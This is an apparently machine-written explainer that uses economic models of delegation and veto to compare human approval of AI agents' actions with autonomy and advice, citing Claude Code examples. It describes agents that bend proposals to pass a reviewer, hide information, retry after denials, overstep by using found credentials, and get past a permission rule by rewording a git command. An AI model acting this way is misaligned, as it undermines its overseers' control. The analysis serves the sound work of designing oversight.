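# Human approval of AI agents' proposals compared with delegation when objectives differ

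## The choice between autonomy, advice and approval

Someone who relies on a better-informed party to act for her must choose how much of the decision to hand over. She can let that party decide alone, ask for its recommendation and then decide herself, or have it submit proposals that she accepts or refuses. Economists and political scientists have compared these arrangements since at least the early 1980s, mostly in legislatures and companies, where a ministry drafts regulations for a parliament or a board proposes a merger to shareholders. People now face the same choice when they use AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands, editing files and sending data. In all these cases, the better-informed party may prefer a somewhat different outcome, and every way of using its knowledge lets that preference influence the result to some extent.

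### A command that waits for an answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers an everyday example of approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, before the agent runs a command such as `npm test` in manual mode, it shows the user the command with a short description and asks whether to proceed. The command runs if the user says yes. Saying no ends the agent's turn unless the user gives a reason, which the agent then takes into account as it continues.

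Few people would refuse an agent's request to run a test suite. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026 with examples adapted from the company's incident log, describes a harder case. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The deletion would be hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

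If a prompt had shown her this command, she might have refused it for either of two reasons. The agent may have mistaken branches that colleagues still needed for abandoned ones. Or it may have had the facts right but given more weight than she does to a tidy repository and less to keeping old work. Better information fixes the first problem but not the second, and it can make the second worse because a better-informed agent pursues the wrong aim more accurately.

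Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions, which divide fairly well into failures of knowledge and differences in objective. Honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, are failures of knowledge. Prompt injection (instructions planted in a file or web page that turn the agent to an attacker's task) and a misaligned model (one that pursues a goal of its own) are differences in objective. Overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help but takes a step she would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find, is harder to place. For an approval rule, it works like a difference in objective even without a hostile motive, because the agent gives less weight to the user's boundaries than she does. In the same post, Anthropic reported that it was not seeing models with goals of their own in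 practice at the time.

Most of the theory assumes that the agent knows everything relevant, which isolates the effect of its different objective on the decision.

### Who moves, and in what order

The *principal* is the person whose interests the decision should serve, and who may hold the power to approve. The *agent* is the better-informed party, human or AI, that decides, advises or proposes. The *state* is the fact, known to the agent but not to the principal, that determines which decision is best. In the example above, the state is which branches anybody still needs. The *bias*, written b, is the distance between the decision the agent wants and the one the principal would want if she knew the state. Here, "wants" refers only to which decisions the agent selects, so a bias can come from a habit left over from training as well as from an ulterior motive.

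In all three arrangements the agent first learns the state. They differ in what follows.

| Arrangement | The agent's move | The principal's move | What takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation (autonomy) | Picks a decision | None | The agent's decision |
| Advice (cheap talk) | Sends a message that costs nothing and binds nobody | Picks any decision she likes | The principal's decision |
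| Approval gate (veto) | Proposes a decision | Accepts or refuses | The proposal, or the default after a refusal |

*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) distinguishes delegation, advice and approval by what the principal may substitute for the decision the agent names. Under delegation she may substitute nothing, under advice she may substitute any decision, and at an approval gate she may substitute only one decision fixed beforehand, called the *default*. On this definition, a gate gives the principal less freedom than advice does, even though human approval is commonly seen as the tightest form of control. If an agent proposes a deletion and the reviewer can see that a smaller one would be right, she cannot order it and must choose between the whole command and the default.

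A proposal can take effect by default. In British delegated legislation, one of Mylovanov's examples, a regulation under the negative procedure becomes law unless Parliament disapproves it within 40 days, while one under the affirmative procedure needs Parliament's explicit approval. In Claude Code, a command does not run if the user answers "no" without further instructions.

Coding tools already offer delegation and approval as settings. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which is delegation. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a `never` policy, under which the agent does not stop for approval, and an `untrusted` policy, under which it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. A user who asks either tool what to type, and then types whatever she thinks best, is taking advice. The arrangement depends on the mechanism that decides which actions take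 effect. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do in Claude Code, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. A user who tells a model to ask first, but gives it unrestricted access to the shell, has still delegated and is relying on the model to comply.

A principal may accept the narrow choice at a gate, even though taking advice would keep every option open, because she often lacks the qualifications or time to develop a counterproposal, or would find one too expensive, as Mylovanov observes. A gate is also simpler than a *limit*, a rule fixed in advance that forbids some decisions and leaves the agent free among the rest. Whoever writes a limit must describe the forbidden decisions, whereas a gate requires only a default. That description can be awkward to write. In Claude Code, for example, a rule that refuses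 commands beginning with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which performs the same operation, but a human who reads either command can see that it is a push.

### The running example

The comparison needs a case simple enough to calculate, and the literature has a standard one, which Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, introduced and which Mylovanov also uses. The state s is a number between 0 and 1, every value equally likely. The decision d may be any real number. The principal would like the decision to equal the state, and her *loss* is the squared distance between them:

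loss = (d − s)²

The agent prefers the decision d = s + b, where b > 0, and its loss is (d − s − b)². For example, d could be how thorough a clean-up is and s how thorough it should be, so the agent always wants to go further by the same amount, b. The principal knows b and the probability of each state, but not s itself.

Because the loss is the square of the miss, doubling the miss quadruples the loss. If the state is 0.3 and b is 0.1, an agent free to choose picks 0.4, and the principal's loss is 0.01. The principal must choose an arrangement before anyone knows the state, so she judges it by her expected loss, the average over all states. Without help, she would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. This is the most she could gain from the agent's knowledge, since an agent with full knowledge and no bias would reduce the loss to zero.

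### Why the rule changes the proposals

In the theory, an agent's proposals change once a reviewer is in place, so an approval gate can't be evaluated by counting how many of the agent's current proposals a careful reviewer would refuse. The theory models this with an *equilibrium*, in which each side acts in the way that serves it best, given what it expects of the other and what it can infer from the other's behaviour.

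Advice is the simplest case. Suppose b is 0.1, so the agent wants a decision 0.1 above the state, and the state is 0.3. If the principal takes the agent's report at face value, the agent reports 0.4 to get the decision it wants. If she subtracts 0.1 from every report, the agent reports 0.5, and it can offset any other fixed correction in the same way. Crawford and Sobel showed that the agent's reports therefore become coarse. The range of states divides into intervals, and a report reveals only which interval the state lies in. The agent has no reason to misreport the interval, because it can no longer exaggerate slightly, and reporting the next interval would move the decision further than it wants. Reports reveal more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

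At an approval gate, the adjustment appears in the agent's proposals. In this example, the default is 0 and the bias is large (b = 0.4) to make the effect easy to see. The state is again 0.3, so the agent's ideal decision is 0.7.

Suppose first that the principal can observe the state. She would refuse 0.7, because accepting it would leave her 0.4 from her ideal of 0.3, while refusing would leave her only 0.3 away. An agent that foresees this proposes 0.6 instead. That is as far from her ideal as the default is, and she accepts it (assuming that she accepts when the two are equally good). The approval gate reduces her loss from 0.16 under delegation to 0.09, even though she refuses nothing and the log would show an approval rate of 100%.

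When the state is hidden from her again, the principal might assume that the agent always proposes the state plus 0.4, so that she can recover the state by subtraction. If so, accepting always leaves her 0.4 from her ideal, while refusing leaves her as far from it as the state is from 0. She should therefore accept only when the state is at least 0.4, which means accepting proposals of 0.8 and above. But this rule changes what the agent proposes. In state 0.3, proposing its ideal of 0.7 would bring a refusal and a decision of 0, while 0.8 would be accepted and is only 0.1 above its ideal, so it proposes 0.8. It does the same in every state between 0 and 0.4. A principal who receives 0.8 can then infer only that the state lies in that range, at 0.2 on average. For such states the default is closer to her ideal than 0.8 is, so her rule leads her to accept a proposal she should refuse.

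In an equilibrium, the agent's proposals are its best choice given which ones she accepts, and her acceptances are her best choice given what she can infer about the state from each proposal. As Mylovanov notes, a gate typically has several equilibria because the theory largely leaves open what she should believe when she sees a proposal that the agent was never expected to make. Advice also has several, though Sobel and Crawford showed, under some further assumptions, that before the state is known both sides do best in the one with the most intervals. Any claim that one arrangement beats another therefore assumes something about which equilibrium the two sides will play.

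### What the example leaves out

Unlike the principal in the example, who has no information of her own, the user with the old branches knew what she had meant by "clean up", and the agent was guessing. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) treats a principal with private information as a separate case from an uninformed one. The informed principal may well be the more common case when humans review AI agents' proposals.

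In the example, it also takes no effort for the agent to learn the state or for the principal to read and understand each proposal. The agent is never wrong about the state, so the example excludes the honest mistakes on Anthropic's list.

Assuming that the principal knows the agent's bias b is a stronger assumption for AI than for the committees and managers that economists had in mind. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls it unrealistic for AI systems and models a principal who is unsure of both the agent's values and its competence. The paper adds a third unknown, called reach, because an AI system may have options that a human lacks, so handing it a task changes which decisions come up at all. Prompt injection makes the assumption even less plausible, since the bias then depends on what the agent has read.

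Finally, the example has only one round, whereas a real refusal often leads to another. According to Anthropic, when the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the denial and looks for a safer route, and the program stops and turns to the human only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The default after a refusal in such a system is therefore partly another attempt, which means the agent can learn which actions the reviewer allows.

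### What a gate has to earn

A gate is worth having only if the harmful decisions it stops or deters outweigh the information, the good proposals and the time that it costs. In the terms of the example, the principal should prefer a gate to some alternative when

expected loss with the gate + cost of review < expected loss with the alternative

where the cost of review is her time and the delay, expressed in the same units as the loss, and the alternative is delegation or advice, whichever would serve her better. In some states the gate brings the decision closer to her ideal, because she refuses a bad proposal or because the agent never makes it. In others it takes the decision further away. She may refuse something that was better than the default, or the agent may bend its proposal towards what she will accept and so hide what it knows, as when every state from 0 to 0.4 produced a proposal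 of 0.8.

Deterrence is the easiest of these items to miss, and economists have disagreed about how much it matters. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite result in a model where the prospect of a veto leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals it would otherwise make.

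Deterrence also makes the usage figures from coding agents hard to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement that an automated reviewer would replace the human one by default on most paid plans. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, and its own test with planted dangerous commands supports that reading. The rate alone does not establish this, because it would be just as high if the proposals were harmless or if the agent had learned to propose only what users approve. Whether language models adapt to their reviewers as agents do in the theory is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between behaviour within a session and habits acquired in training.

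Human approval visibly slows work, though the delay is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted the automated reviewer, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for merging). This is the company's own figure, and the developers who switched may already have been more productive. It also compares two kinds of review, since the automated check is itself a gate. The figure suggests how much output is lost when a person has to answer each prompt, and human approval is worthwhile only if it improves decisions enough to make up for that loss.

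## Comparing the three arrangements when the default is fixed

The expected loss of each arrangement can be calculated by hand, because every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the loss is a squared distance. Most of the figures below use a bias of b = 0.1 and, for the approval gate, a default of d = 0.5. In the clean-up example, these values mean that the agent always wants to clean up somewhat more thoroughly than the user would, and that a refusal leads to a moderately thorough routine clean-up. The default stays fixed here, since choosing it is a separate problem.

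Under delegation, the agent picks s + b, which misses the principal's ideal by b in every state, so her expected loss is b², or 0.01.

### Advice

Suppose the principal asks the agent only whether the state is low or high, and they agree that "low" means below 0.5. If she hears "low", she chooses 0.25, the average of the low states, and if she hears "high", she chooses 0.75. In state 0.45 the agent wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it reports "high" despite the agreed cutoff.

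The agent will report truthfully which side of a line the state is on only if it is indifferent between the principal's two decisions when the state is on the line. With b = 0.1, that line is at 0.3. The principal then chooses 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. When the state is 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two decisions. It prefers 0.15 in lower states and 0.65 in higher ones, so it has no reason to misreport.

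The same condition fixes the lines when there are more than two intervals. Call the dividing points a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. The principal picks the midpoint of whichever interval the agent reports. At the dividing point aᵢ the agent's ideal, aᵢ + b, must lie halfway between two neighbouring midpoints:

aᵢ + b = (aᵢ₋₁ + 2aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/4

Rearranged, this becomes

(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

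so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. Low reports are fairly precise and high ones are vague.

Since the intervals grow, only a limited number fit between 0 and 1. If the shortest has length ℓ, then N intervals have total length Nℓ + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Because ℓ must be positive, N intervals fit only if 2N(N−1)b < 1. At most two intervals fit when the bias b is 0.1, three when it is 0.05, and seven when it is 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, only one interval fits, so the principal learns nothing.

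Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance between the state and the midpoint is ℓ²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability ℓ. The expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. For the intervals of length 0.3 and 0.7 this comes to (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. In general it is

loss from advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3

where N is the largest number of intervals that fits. N equal intervals would cost 1/(12N²), and the other term is the price of making them unequal. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist. They supplied a correct version, and the theorem itself stands.

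The formula assumes that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium available, but they may not. Every smaller number of intervals is also an equilibrium, down to a single one, which economists call babbling. In that equilibrium the agent's reports carry no information, the principal ignores them, and her loss is 1/12, the same as with no adviser. Neither side can escape from babbling alone. An agent that starts to report carefully gains nothing while the principal ignores its reports, and she has no reason to listen to reports that carry no information. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), which compares advice with delegation when the agent must also gather its information, counts this risk against advice because it finds only one equilibrium under delegation.

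### Why delegation does better than advice

Delegation is better than advice, even in the most informative equilibrium, whenever the agent's reports distinguish at least two intervals. N² − 1 is then at least 3, so the b²(N²−1)/3 term in the loss from advice is at least b², the entire loss under delegation. The loss from advice also includes 1/(12N²). With two intervals, the gap is exactly 1/48, or about 0.021, whatever the bias. This is the uniform case of Dessein's result that a principal should delegate rather than communicate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty.

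Every interval except the lowest is longer than 4b, and an interval of length 4b already produces an average squared miss of (4b)²/12, or about 1.33b². For most states, the principal therefore loses more from the imprecision that keeps the agent honest than she would from the agent's bias.

Mylovanov explains the result by treating any arrangement as a menu of decisions from which the agent in effect chooses. Advice offers the agent a few widely spaced decisions, while delegation offers all of them. Removing the decisions between two points on the menu leaves the average decision in the affected states unchanged, because the agent chooses the higher point about as often as the lower one. But the gap between the decision and each side's ideal becomes more variable, which makes both sides worse off under a squared loss.

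Better alignment reduces the loss under both advice and delegation, but proportionally more under delegation. With a bias of 0.1, the loss under advice is only about 3 times the loss under delegation. With a bias of 0.01, it is 33 times as large, at about 0.0033 compared with 0.0001. Someone who has made an agent nearly share her objectives but keeps every decision to herself as a precaution therefore gives up most of the benefit the alignment could have given her.

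Delegation stops being worthwhile when the bias b exceeds about 0.29, because her loss from delegating, b², is then greater than 1/12, the loss she would have if she decided alone. Since 1/12 is also the variance of the state, she should delegate if the bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what she doesn't know. When the bias is between 0.25 and 0.29, she should delegate even though the same agent could tell her nothing useful as an adviser.

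This comparison depends on the principal's ability to leave the agent's decision alone. If the agent picks 0.4 in state 0.3, she can subtract the known bias of 0.1 and see that 0.3 would suit her better. *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that in this uniform, squared-loss setting, any misalignment makes the principal willing to override the recommendation, so advice cannot reproduce the outcome of delegation. Once the agent expects her to correct its choices, it stops revealing the state through them. A user who edits the agent's work whenever she can infer a better answer is taking advice, even if she calls it delegation, and she should expect the losses that come with advice.

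The case against advice also depends on the agent reporting strategically. An adviser that wants s + b but truthfully reports s would reduce the principal's loss to zero and bear the loss from the disagreement itself, so neither a gate nor delegation could improve on its advice. Language models might do this, since developers train them to be honest as well as to complete tasks. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests for this with a benchmark that puts language models in the adviser's role in this game and compares the number of intervals their messages distinguish with the largest number the theory allows. A model that distinguishes more intervals reveals more than a strategic adviser would in any of these interval equilibria. Fewer intervals are harder to interpret, because the model may be playing a less informative equilibrium or simply communicating badly. One arm of the benchmark, with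 eight models, four biases and 200 states, tells the model only how many intervals the theory predicts.

### Adding a veto

Under approval, the agent proposes a decision that the principal can accept or refuse, and the default d = 0.5 takes effect if she refuses. We can find one equilibrium by working out which proposals she would accept.

The human accepts the agent's ideal when it is below the default. In state 0.2, the agent proposes its ideal of 0.3. She infers the state from this proposal and accepts it, because the default of 0.5 is even further above what she wants. The same is true in every state up to d − b = 0.4, where the agent's ideal equals the default.

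In states just above the default, the agent no longer reveals the state honestly through its proposal. In state 0.55, the agent would like 0.65. If its proposal revealed the state, the principal would refuse, since the default is only 0.05 from her ideal and the proposal is 0.1 from it. She would accept a revealing proposal only if the state were at least d + b = 0.6, which means a proposal of at least 0.7. But if she accepted 0.7, the agent would also propose it in states between 0.5 and 0.6, because 0.7 is closer to its ideal than the default is. The average state in which it proposed 0.7 would then be only 0.55, and at that average she prefers the default.

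So the lowest proposal that she accepts above the default must be higher. Call it p, and suppose that she also accepts everything above p. The agent proposes p from the state where it is indifferent between p and the default, (d + p)/2 − b, up to the state where p is its ideal, p − b. The average of those states is (d + 3p)/4 − b. With a squared loss, the principal accepts p if that average is at least halfway between d and p:

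(d + 3p)/4 − b ≥ (d + p)/2

This simplifies to p ≥ d + 4b. With a default of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, she rejects every proposal between 0.5 and 0.9. The agent's best response divides the states into four ranges.

| State | Proposal | How far the decision is above her ideal | Contribution to her loss | With b = 0.1, d = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to d − b | s + b, the agent's ideal | b | b²(d − b) | 0.0040 |
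| d − b to d + b | d, the default | From b down to −b | (2/3)b³ | 0.0007 |
| d + b to d + 3b | d + 4b | From 3b down to b | (26/3)b³ | 0.0087 |
| d + 3b to 1 | s + b, the agent's ideal | b | b²(1 − d − 3b) | 0.0020 |

The contributions add up to

loss with the gate = b² + (16/3)b³

or about 0.0153 in the example. The formula holds as long as all four ranges exist, which requires d ≥ b and d + 3b ≤ 1. If the default is 0, the range below it disappears and the loss becomes b² + 6b³, or 0.016.

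The principal therefore loses less under the gate than under advice (0.031) but more than under delegation (0.010). As the table shows, the threat of refusal holds the agent to the default in states from 0.4 to 0.6. The default is better for her on average than the agent's own choice, so this reduces her loss by 0.0013 compared with delegation. In states from 0.6 to 0.8, the agent asks for more than it wants because 0.9 is the smallest increase she would find credible, and this increases her loss by 0.0067. Likewise, if a user's refusals make small extensions of a task impossible, the agent extends the task further than it otherwise would.

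The agent is also worse off when the human keeps the veto, with an expected loss of (16/3)b³, or 0.0053, whereas under delegation it always gets its ideal. Both sides would prefer that she give up the veto, provided the agent could rely on her not to take it back.

Political scientists know this game as the closed rule. A committee that has studied an issue sends a bill to the full legislature, which may pass it unamended or reject it and keep existing law. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) analysed the closed rule in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, using an equilibrium of the form just derived. Under an open rule, the legislature may amend the bill as it likes, so the bill is only advice. On the figures above, the legislature does better under the closed rule, even though it has fewer choices, because a committee that can count on its bill passing as written has more reason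 to put what it knows into the bill.

### Other equilibria at the same gate

The derivation assumed that the principal accepts every proposal above the lowest acceptable one. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, found a more informative equilibrium by dropping that assumption. In the example, the agent proposes the default of 0.5 in states from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.7 in states from 0.5 to 0.7, and 0.9 in states from 0.7 to 0.8. Everywhere else it gets its ideal. Because the principal refuses everything between 0.7 and 0.9, an agent in state 0.65, which would like 0.75, settles for 0.7. Including such states raises the average state behind that proposal to 0.6, which is just high enough to make her indifferent between 0.7 and the default, so she can accept 0.7.

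The principal's loss in this equilibrium is b² + (4/3)b³, or 0.0113. The gate still produces a larger loss than delegation, but the difference is a quarter of what it was.

Dessein used Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium because it was the most informative one known, which left open whether a more informative one might reverse the ranking. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) settled the question in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, a working paper later published as *Equilibrium informativeness in veto games* (2018). They gave a procedure that constructs every equilibrium. It starts from the state in which the default is the agent's ideal and works outwards, choosing one interval endpoint at a time. Each choice must leave the agent indifferent at any jump between two decisions and the principal willing to accept. Often a whole range of endpoints meets these conditions at each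 step, so there are many more equilibria than under advice, which has only a finite number for a given bias. They then proved that, for defaults in the middle of the range, Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium is the most informative.

They measure informativeness by how little the gap between the decision and the state varies, but the principal's loss also depends on the gap's average size. In a footnote they describe a less informative equilibrium that she prefers. The agent behaves as before in most states, but in the highest states, from 1 − 2b to 1, it proposes 1 − b because she rejects anything higher. With b = 0.1, that caps decisions at 0.9. The cap reduces her loss by exactly as much as the distortion around the default increases it, so her loss is 0.01 under both the gate and delegation.

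If the default is 0, a cap of this kind can make the principal's loss smaller under the gate than under delegation. In one equilibrium, the agent proposes 0.1 in states up to 0.1, 0.3 in states between 0.1 and 0.2, its ideal in states between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.9 in higher states. The principal's loss is then 0.0093, compared with 0.01 under delegation. With the same agent and default, the loss under the gate can also be 0.016, depending on what the principal and the agent expect of each other.

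These better outcomes deserve less weight if the principal would not really refuse a proposal above the cap. Suppose that an agent unexpectedly proposes 0.95 when the default is 0.5. The principal refuses only if she infers that the average state behind the proposal is below 0.725. That seems odd, because agents in states above 0.8 have the most to gain from such a proposal. The theory permits this inference because it does not restrict her beliefs about unexpected proposals, but a designer should hesitate to rely on it. By contrast, Lubensky and Schmidbauer note that Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium survives several standard restrictions on such beliefs.

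At the other extreme, she may refuse everything above the default. This is an equilibrium too: if she reads every such proposal as exaggeration, the agent has no reason to make one, and nothing ever corrects her. The agent then gets its ideal up to state d − b, and the default takes effect in all higher states. Her loss is

b²(d − b) + (b³ + (1 − d)³)/3

which comes to 0.046 in the example. That is worse than advice and more than four times the cost of delegation. The table compares the arrangements at a default of 0.5. The columns for Krishna and Morgan and for Gilligan and Krehbiel stop at b = 0.15 because those equilibria, in the form described here, require d + 3b ≤ 1.

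| Bias | Delegation | Best advice | Gate, Krishna and Morgan | Gate, Gilligan and Krehbiel | Gate, nothing above the default accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | 0.0027 | 0.0032 | 0.0428 |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | 0.0113 | 0.0153 | 0.0460 |
| 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0433 | 0.0270 | 0.0405 | 0.0507 |
| 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 | – | – | 0.0563 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | – | – | 0.0625 |
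| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | – | – | 0.0687 |

When the bias is small, which equilibrium arises matters far more than whether the principal delegates or uses a gate. With b = 0.05, the loss under a gate is almost the same as under delegation if the two sides understand each other, but 17 times as large if the principal distrusts every ambitious proposal.

A designer can't tell from theory alone which of these equilibria to expect. Lubensky and Schmidbauer cite the laboratory experiments in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2016) as some support for Gilligan and Krehbiel's approach, though those experiments had several advisers instead of one. People may well settle on the simpler equilibrium, because Krishna and Morgan's requires the principal to accept 0.7, refuse 0.8 and accept 0.9, a pattern that few reviewers would arrive at on their own.

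### When the veto overtakes delegation

Dessein's result has a bias threshold, which Mylovanov restates for the uniform case as b = (1 − d)/3, where d is the default. Delegation is strictly better than the veto for any risk-averse principal when the bias is up to that threshold, and the veto is better above it if she isn't too risk-averse. With a default of 0.5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17.

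It is also the bias at which d + 3b reaches 1. Below it, the agent still gets its ideal in some high states, and the misses in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium average exactly b. They range from 0 to 2b around the default, whereas under delegation every miss is b. A principal who cared only about the average size of the miss would be indifferent between the two arrangements, but even a slight dislike of large misses would make her prefer delegation.

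Above the threshold, the top of the range cuts this pattern short. The states that drop out are ones in which the decision would have been more than b too high, so the average miss falls below b. With b = 0.2, the average miss is 0.195 in the most informative equilibrium and 0.2 under delegation, so a principal who weighs misses in proportion to their size prefers the gate. If she squares them, her loss is 0.048 with the gate and 0.040 under delegation, so she prefers to delegate. Just above Dessein's threshold, the squared loss that this literature uses for convenience therefore already makes her too risk-averse to prefer the gate.

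With squared losses and a default of 0.5, the most informative equilibrium starts to outperform delegation at a bias of roughly 0.22. For the equilibrium in which the principal refuses everything above the default, this happens at a bias of exactly 0.25, where her loss is 0.0625 under both arrangements. Lubensky and Schmidbauer show that other equilibria, in which she accepts some proposals above the default, exist until the bias reaches 1 − d, which is 0.5 here. Beyond that point, she refuses them all in every equilibrium.

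Keeping the veto is worthwhile only when the conflict is what Dessein calls "extreme". A bias of 0.25 fits that description, because the agent's advice would be worthless and its ideal decision is off by a quarter of the range of states. An agent with a bias of 0.05 or 0.1 is more like an assistant whose judgement the user broadly shares, and in the model the user does better without a veto over such an agent.

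That recommendation rests on the assumption that every state is equally likely. Marino, whose model favours the veto, suggested that the disagreement with Dessein came from the default, which is low in his model and higher in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace it instead to how likely each state is. The gate does best in states just below the default, from d − b to d, where the agent would like slightly more than the default and doesn't get it. If these states become more common and the relative likelihood of all the others stays the same, the equilibrium doesn't change, because neither side's incentives depend on how often each range occurs. But with b = 0.1 and d = 0.5, the gate in Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium beats delegation once states between 0.4 and 0.5 make up more than a quarter of all cases, compared with a tenth when all states are equally likely. A user who finds that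 the default is nearly always about right should therefore give little weight to Dessein's ranking, even if her agent's bias is small.

The constant bias is another assumption that favours delegation. An agent that wants s + b still wants less when less is appropriate, so its free choice reveals the state. Some agents want the same decision regardless of the state, like a salesperson on commission who would always sell the most expensive model. Such an agent's choice reveals nothing, even when it is limited to a range, because the agent always picks the top. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that, in this case, the principal can do no better than a veto mechanism, in which the outcome is either the status quo or one other option that depends on what the agent reports. Delegation may therefore suit an AI agent that goes slightly too far in every task but not one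 that pursues a fixed goal whatever the task requires, so the case for a gate depends on the kind of bias as well as its size.

### A veto that nobody uses

In all these equilibria, the principal can accept every proposal she receives, because an agent that expects a refusal proposes the default or something else she will accept. Mylovanov's general construction has the same property, since the agent proposes only what the principal will approve, knowing she would refuse anything else. Under this theory, a gate that works perfectly would have a 100% approval rate. The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is high but below 100%.

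The veto nevertheless changes the decision in 40% of states when b = 0.1, those from 0.4 to 0.8, because the agent stops making some proposals. Under delegation, the agent's decisions are spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. With the gate, in Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, a fifth of all proposals are exactly 0.5, another fifth are exactly 0.9, and none lie in between. An auditor with a record of the agent's decisions before the gate existed could look for that gap. The approval rate wouldn't help her, because it would be just as high with a careless reviewer.

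In both legislative equilibria, the average decision is the same as under delegation, even though the approval gate makes some decisions more moderate and others more extreme. An auditor who checked only whether the gate had made the agent more moderate overall would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe a case where this matters in practice. A doctor who earns more from more treatment advises a patient who can refuse it but can't prescribe for himself, so the default is no treatment. Studies of such incentives usually measure how much extra treatment patients receive. In the model, the doctor also misstates the diagnosis to keep the patient from refusing, understating some illnesses and overstating others, and the harm to the patient from poorly matched treatment can exceed the harm from overtreatment. More generous insurance improves the match without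 changing the average amount of treatment. A patient who pays less at the time of treatment wants something closer to what the doctor wants, so the doctor has less reason to misreport.

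## Choosing the default that follows a refusal

In the example so far, a refusal has led to a decision of 0.5, a value picked for convenience. People who design real gates can often choose what follows a refusal. Mylovanov cites the 2006 appropriation act for the US Department of Homeland Security, which set aside $340 million for a system to track foreign visitors but barred the department from using $160 million of it until congressional committees had approved a spending plan. Without approval, the department could still spend the other $180 million. The same act provided $456 million for customs computer systems, but the department could spend none of that without approval.

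One way to judge a default is to compare its result with the best the principal could get under any rule, given that she can't observe the state.

### The best limit when the bias is known

Any arrangement in effect gives the agent a menu of decisions, so limiting the agent to that menu would produce the same outcome. Mylovanov takes this observation from the economist Bengt Holmström. The best limit therefore does as well as any arrangement can, as long as the principal does not pay the agent for particular decisions or leave the outcome to a lottery.

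In the running example, the best limit forbids every decision above 1 − b and permits the rest. Gaps lower down would not help, for the same reason that the widely spaced decisions under advice do worse than delegation. A cap at the top does help. If the cap is c, the agent chooses c in every state from c − b to 1, and a small change in the cap alters the decision only in those states. The best cap is therefore their average:

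c = (c − b + 1)/2, which gives c = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The agent reaches it in states from 0.8 to 1, whose average is indeed 0.9.

The principal's loss has two parts. In states up to 1 − 2b, the agent gets its ideal and misses hers by b, which contributes b²(1 − 2b). In the remaining states the decision is 1 − b, so the miss runs evenly from b too high to b too low. Its average square is b²/3, and these states make up a share 2b of the total, so they contribute (2/3)b³. Together,

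loss with the best limit = b² − (4/3)b³

or 0.0087 when b = 0.1, compared with 0.0100 under delegation. The formula holds up to a bias of 0.5. At that point the cap is also 0.5, the agent always chooses it, and the principal's loss is 1/12, the same as if she had decided alone.

Mylovanov credits the solution for squared losses to Holmström and to Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) derived the best set of permitted decisions for a much wider range of preferences. That set can have gaps, but they found that a single interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, so a simple cap can also be best in cases other than this example.

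### Setting the default at the cap

Like delegation, a limit works only if the principal can promise not to overrule the agent's choices, even when those choices reveal the state. Mylovanov shows that a gate can produce the same decisions as the limit without this promise if the default is 1 − b.

If the agent's bias is 0.1 and the default is 0.9, then in state 0.2 the agent proposes its ideal, 0.3. The principal infers the state and sees that the proposal is 0.1 too high. But refusing it would bring a decision of 0.9, which is 0.7 too high, so she accepts. The same reasoning applies to every proposal below the default, because the agent's bias puts the proposal above her ideal and the default is higher still. She has no reason to refuse these proposals, so the agent can safely reveal what it knows.

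From state 0.8 upwards, the agent wants 0.9 or more. If the principal refuses everything above 0.9, the agent proposes 0.9. (Mylovanov's working paper places this switch at state 1 − b, but the agent's ideal decision reaches the cap at 1 − 2b.) In every state, the decisions are then the same as under the best limit.

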